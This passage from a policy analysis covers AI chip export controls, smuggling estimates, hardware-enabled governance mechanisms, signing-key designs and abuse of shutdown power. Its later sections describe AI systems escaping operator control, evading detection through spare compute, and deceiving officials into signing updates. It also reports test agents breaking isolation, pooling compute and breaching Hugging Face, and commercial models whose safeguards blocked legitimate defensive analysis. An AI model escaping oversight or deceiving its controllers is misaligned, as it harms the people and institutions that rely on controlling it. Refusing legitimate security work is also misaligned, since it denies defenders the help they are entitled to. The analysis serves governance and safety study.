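- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. Under the latest text, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban.

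None of the three was law by 4 December, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. It has passed one every year for half a century, so passage looked likely. Momentum had grown after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to smuggling. Events like that can shorten the legislative stage, but nobody can plan when they will happen.

A related bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would clearly authorise the Commerce Department to regulate rented computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The Senate also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected with their help, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards could help find chips that have no tracking feature.

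The Chip Security Act would be much more useful against smuggling than for verifying a treaty, since Chinese officials could not use it to check American promises. The act applies to exported chips, and nearly three-quarters of AI compute stays in the United States. If that share doesn't change, the act could reach at most 28 percent of new compute worldwide. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, that would be about 24 percent of all compute after two years.

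### The November rule on shipments

The rule that BIS released on 16 November also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that officials think chips sent to these countries are more likely to end up in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule brings in a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for certain preapproved organisations.

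American companies can send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. These must include the product, quantity, destination and any further users, according to National Law Review. Reporting requires no change to the chips and could gradually give officials the kind of registry that a verification system needs.

Unlike a feature on new chips, the rule also covers data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue doing so.

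### How many chips smugglers move

Smuggling estimates vary widely because people count different things. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, but purchases aren't proof of smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on 23 November (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

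Prosecutors and journalists have found much larger flows. One American case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion, according to the Russian-language report *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). PC Gamer mentions a $160 million smuggling operation that American authorities shut down, and a *Financial Times* estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025.

At about $31,000 per H100, the $160 million operation would amount to roughly 5,000 chips and the $2.5 billion case to at most 80,000. Even 80,000 H100s would be only about half a percent of the installed base in January 2026, so a tracking system could miss all of them and still cover nearly all chips. But 5,000 would be enough to train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about six and a half weeks.

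Legal sales could involve far more chips than smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, about 11 times the upper estimate for the largest smuggling case. None of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If the government let those sales proceed, location checks would only confirm that the chips had reached their approved destinations.

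## Would the mechanisms withstand more capable AI and abuse by their controllers?

A mechanism in nearly every AI chip would still be useless if people could easily disable it, and AI keeps getting better at finding flaws in computer systems. But if nobody can disable the mechanism, whoever controls it may be able to switch off other people's AI. Both problems probably become more serious after transformative AI arrives.

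### Breaking the software or opening the chip

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim complained that policymakers love hardware controls because they assume hardware just works. He pointed out that the iPhone's security took years of work, and guessed that someone could still buy a way to listen in on iPhone calls for about $100 million. At that price, attackers would use it only on very important targets.

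A chip treaty would be such a target. A hundred thousand H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so paying $100 million to unlock them would add only 3 percent to a government's bill. AI could also make such attacks much cheaper. Language models have already written some working exploits for about $24 each, though presumably against far weaker defences.

Software flaws are especially dangerous because one flaw may affect every chip that runs the same firmware, whereas physical tampering takes work on each chip. In the FlexHEG design, opening the sealed enclosure around a chip would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip. If a skilled team needed a day to get into each enclosure without triggering this response, fifty teams would need 200 days to unlock 10,000 chips. A software flaw might let them unlock all of the chips in an afternoon. Better AI could help the teams find a quicker way into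 the enclosures, but they would still have to handle every chip.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) write in *Interim Report* that existing secure enclosures are very complicated to circumvent, but they don't know whether a government could do it or how much it would cost per chip. O'Gara and colleagues also treat protection against governments as an open research problem.

Ansari would accept hardware that shows clear evidence of tampering, and thinks requiring it to be completely tamper-proof is the wrong standard. This approach is much like the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks. Such evidence should deter a company that fears prosecution, but it is less likely to stop a government that expects to win before the inspectors return. If inspectors visit once a month, the government could have almost a month to use the chips before anyone notices.

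### Using AI to defend the chips

Chip designers can use the same AI to look for flaws before attackers do. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG's security processor to be as simple as possible, which should help, because a small program is much easier to check completely than all the software in a data centre. They also suggest formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, and rewards for people who report flaws.

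AI can also help defenders after an attack has begun. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to spot the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A rule that left defenders short of chips could therefore help attackers.

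Defenders have a lasting disadvantage. Designers in 2027 can test a chip only with the AI of 2027, but the chip may still be in use in 2032, when attackers could have more capable AI.

### Keeping chips in guarded data centres

Many attacks on hardware require physical access, which cloud customers don't have. In the interview, Heim said that when a rental ends, the cloud company can reset the hardware, reinstall the firmware and check that nobody has altered it. If a customer does something dangerous during the rental, the company can cut off access at once. That is much harder when the customer has the chip in another country.

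Guards can protect the chips from thieves, but not from the data centre's owner or the government that controls the site. Parties to a treaty would therefore want their own inspectors inside each other's data centres. Heim's most extreme suggestion was a "compute bank", a group of data centres run by an international agency. He modelled it on a similar idea for nuclear fuel, and thought a trusted operator might make special features in the chips unnecessary. But a host country could still seize a data centre, and the agency would have great power over who could build the most advanced AI.

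### Who signs the updates

A manufacturer can't change a feature fixed in silicon once it has sold the chip, so it can't repair flaws found later. Fixed limits also go out of date. Suppose a chip can never connect to a group of chips above a certain size. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the largest permitted group can do 243 times as much after five years.

Updates solve both problems, but they give power to whoever approves them. A chip accepts only updates digitally signed with the right secret key. Whoever holds that key could repair a flaw, tighten a limit or remove it. Owners might ignore updates they dislike, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if it went too long without one, perhaps three months.

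Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, write that the power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. To share it, a chip could require signatures from *k* of *n* parties. It would then take *n* − *k* + 1 parties to block an update, because their refusal would leave too few willing signers. With five parties, the choice looks like this:

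| Signatures required | Parties needed to impose a rule | Parties needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A high signature threshold protects chip owners from bad rules. But if chips stop working without regular updates, it also lets a few parties shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With only two countries signing, no threshold avoids both problems. If one signature is enough, either country can impose rules on the other. If both are required, either country can shut down all the chips, and a country with its own supply of unlocked chips could threaten to do so while risking little itself.

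Requiring three of five keys, each held by a different party, makes theft harder. If thieves have an independent 5 percent chance of getting each key, they have a 23 percent chance of getting at least one but only about a 0.1 percent chance of getting at least three. But if all five parties store their keys on similar systems, an AI that finds one flaw might get every key. It might also deceive officials into signing.

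Petrie and colleagues suggest that every chip could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. A hospital could then keep a smaller system running if the signers blocked an update. But anyone who disliked the newer rules could return to the basic ones too, so those would have to be strict enough to rely on. They would also go out of date, like any other fixed limit.

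Shared keys are no help if the chips contain a hidden back door. An open design would help, because inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips to see whether they match it. But attackers could study the design too, and with better AI they might find a flaw first. The manufacturer might also keep the AI chip's own design secret, in which case the chip's reports to the security processor couldn't be fully trusted.

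Another proposal is to buy three security processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. Petrie and colleagues warn that this may increase the risk that someone could sabotage the chip through a single compromised processor.

Inspectors could also check random chips at the factories, but they might miss a small number of altered ones. If a factory altered 10 chips out of 100,000, and inspectors scanned 1,000 at random, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. That may be good enough for a treaty, since 10 chips can do little, but a back door in 10 chips could let someone steal a valuable model. Petrie and colleagues also leave open how the system should recover from a faulty update or a stolen or deleted key.

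### Chips from outside the system

These protections don't restrain anyone who has chips without the mechanism. To make its own chips, a rival would need competitive designs, advanced factories, the machines to equip them and enough fast memory.

The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports to China, the American advantage in chips made in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times, which can be used to estimate China's own production. If the world added 24 million H100 equivalents that year, in line with recent growth, and 72 percent of them went to the United States, China would make roughly 350,000 to 820,000 H100 equivalents. This calculation combines estimates from different organisations, so it is only a rough guide.

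Even the lower figure is enough to break a limit on training. If China could connect 350,000 H100s well enough, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week. But this production would give China only 2 to 5 percent as many new AI workers as the United States, if both used their chips equally well. A country can therefore break a ban on large training runs with a much smaller independent chip supply than it would need to match its rival's AI labour.

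It can also make rules for other chips pointless. Petrie and colleagues note that limiting chips that have the mechanism to small groups serves little purpose if anyone can build a larger group from chips that lack it.

Ansari warns that the mechanisms may not be ready until about the time chip manufacturing stops being concentrated enough to make them practical. AI that helps design chips and run factories could end that concentration sooner. So could the mechanisms themselves, because a country that doesn't trust them has another reason to fund its own chip production.

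### AI systems that run without permission

An AI system that escapes its operator's control still needs chips. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain.

Heim thought that data centres had a good chance of detecting such a system. A server can run only so many copies of a model, and he expected most data centres to use at least 80 percent of their capacity. Too many unauthorised copies would push out customers' work, and somebody would notice. People noticed cryptocurrency-mining malware in a similar way, because it slowed down their computers, although criminals then tried to make it use less of each processor.

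Spare capacity makes unauthorised AI systems harder to detect. A data centre with 100,000 chips that uses 80 percent of its capacity has the equivalent of 20,000 chips to spare. Operators could look for unauthorised systems by comparing the work their chips do with the work customers have ordered. If the meters recorded 85,000 chip-days of work but customers had ordered only 80,000, something used the other 5,000 without an order. An AI might be able to falsify ordinary records, so a signed count from a separate part of the chip would be valuable. The comparison would not expose an AI that rented chips under a false identity, though checks on customers might catch it.

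Heim also wanted data centres to have a "big red off switch", so that operators who lost control could turn off the computers and investigate. Data centre companies generally don't want one because they compete on uninterrupted service.

The Hugging Face incident shows that AI can also misuse chips it is allowed to use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were not supposed to have contact with one another or the internet. They found ways to communicate, pooled their work and computing power across separate tests, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200.

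Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials, and the next day OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how important it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

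Both companies discovered the problem through security monitoring, not through records of computing power. A location check would not have helped, and a list of authorised users would mostly have shown OpenAI running its own tests. Records of compute per task might have given an earlier clue, because OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the incident. Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it could start shutting down the tests, which would be much harder with an AI whose chips nobody had located.

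### Control over other people's AI

A mechanism that can switch off chips becomes more powerful as AI does more work. If AI did 2 percent of a country's work, losing the AI might cause a recession. If AI did half, the country could hardly function without it. Whoever could switch off the chips could threaten the country without using weapons.

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, including those between states and between branches of government, work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. They cite *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Seizing or keeping power usually requires many people to cooperate, but may require fewer if AI runs important parts of the government.

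Control of chips could make a government's abuse of AI harder to detect and challenge. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have AI that helps them discover and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the powerful. A government that decided who could run advanced models could deny them that help while continuing to use AI itself.

Privacy is another concern. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance or expose companies' trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues reply that their mechanism would be in data-centre chips, not personal devices, and would not send out information without the owner's permission. The point about personal devices is becoming weaker, because people increasingly discuss private matters with AI that runs in data centres. Petrie and colleagues add that a determined government could already make cloud companies monitor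 their customers, though they accept that the mechanism could make mass surveillance more efficient.

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects even to location checks. Hoefer argues that they would create new security weaknesses, reveal sensitive sites and burden honest companies, while smugglers would evade them. He also thought tracking was infeasible at scale. Nvidia's tracking software has since weakened that objection, but a list of where a country keeps its chips would still be valuable to an enemy.

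Foreign governments have an even stronger reason to object. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could help officials find and deactivate chips that reached countries under export controls. Chinese officials would see this as an American off switch inside Chinese data centres, though American officials might see it as ordinary enforcement. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in its H20 chips, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

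Multilateral control is the most direct answer to abuse by the mechanisms' controllers. If an update needs signatures from rival governments, none of them can use the mechanism alone. Petrie and colleagues also describe how multilateral control could help countries share AI. A leading country could install its model on another country's locked chips, and the recipient could then use the model privately and permanently but couldn't copy or change it. However, the governments with keys might work together against everyone else. For example, the United States and China could agree on rules that kept smaller countries from ever building advanced AI.

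A narrower mechanism is safer. If a chip can report its location but can't shut itself down, nobody can use the location feature as an off switch, though the feature also can't stop anyone from breaking a rule. A controller who can update the firmware may be able to add a shutdown function later. Only a limit built into the hardware can firmly rule this out, and such a limit is hard to change if circumstances change. Petrie and colleagues would apply this approach to the part that responds to tampering, separating it from the security processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

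An expiry date on a rule can protect chip owners if the chip then works without the rule, because the controllers have to keep justifying it. But if the chip stops working when its licence expires, the expiry date can threaten owners, who have to keep asking for permission. Governments could combine the two by issuing short licences under a treaty that ended after five years unless all its members renewed it. The chips would need to return to normal operation automatically when the treaty ended, or the last government to control them could keep using the licences.

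### A bad mechanism ready in time

The deadline argument assumes that having a mechanism in place when transformative AI arrives is better than having none. That may not be true if one government or company controls the mechanism. If manufacturers added a shutdown feature to all new chips, nearly all of the world's AI compute could have it three years later. Anyone who then gained sole control of the signing keys would have far more power over AI than export rules could provide.

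Suppose a shutdown feature would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from 10 percent to 7 percent, but would create a 5 percent risk that its controller used it to gain permanent power. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject the feature, but should want it if shared keys and legal limits cut the risk of such abuse to 1 percent.

Petrie and colleagues expect that, even without such a feature, many governments would try to control AI if it became as important to security as nuclear technology, perhaps through extensive inspections and strict limits on who could buy chips. Officials can abuse these powers too. But a government usually needs many people to carry out inspections, some of whom may refuse an unlawful order, while a single signature can affect millions of chips at once.

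Rushing to meet the deadline would increase the danger. Petrie and colleagues say early versions may have to compromise on security, and a weak feature could give an attacker the same power as its rightful controller. Governments could begin with chips that only report information, then add ways to block computations once they had tested the security and agreed who would hold the keys. This would delay enforcement, which could be disastrous if a dangerous system arrived before the blocking features were ready.

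The rules for controlling the mechanism may therefore be needed sooner than the mechanism itself. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so starting work on them only after extremely advanced AI arrives would be too late. A government that held the only key by then would have little reason to share it.
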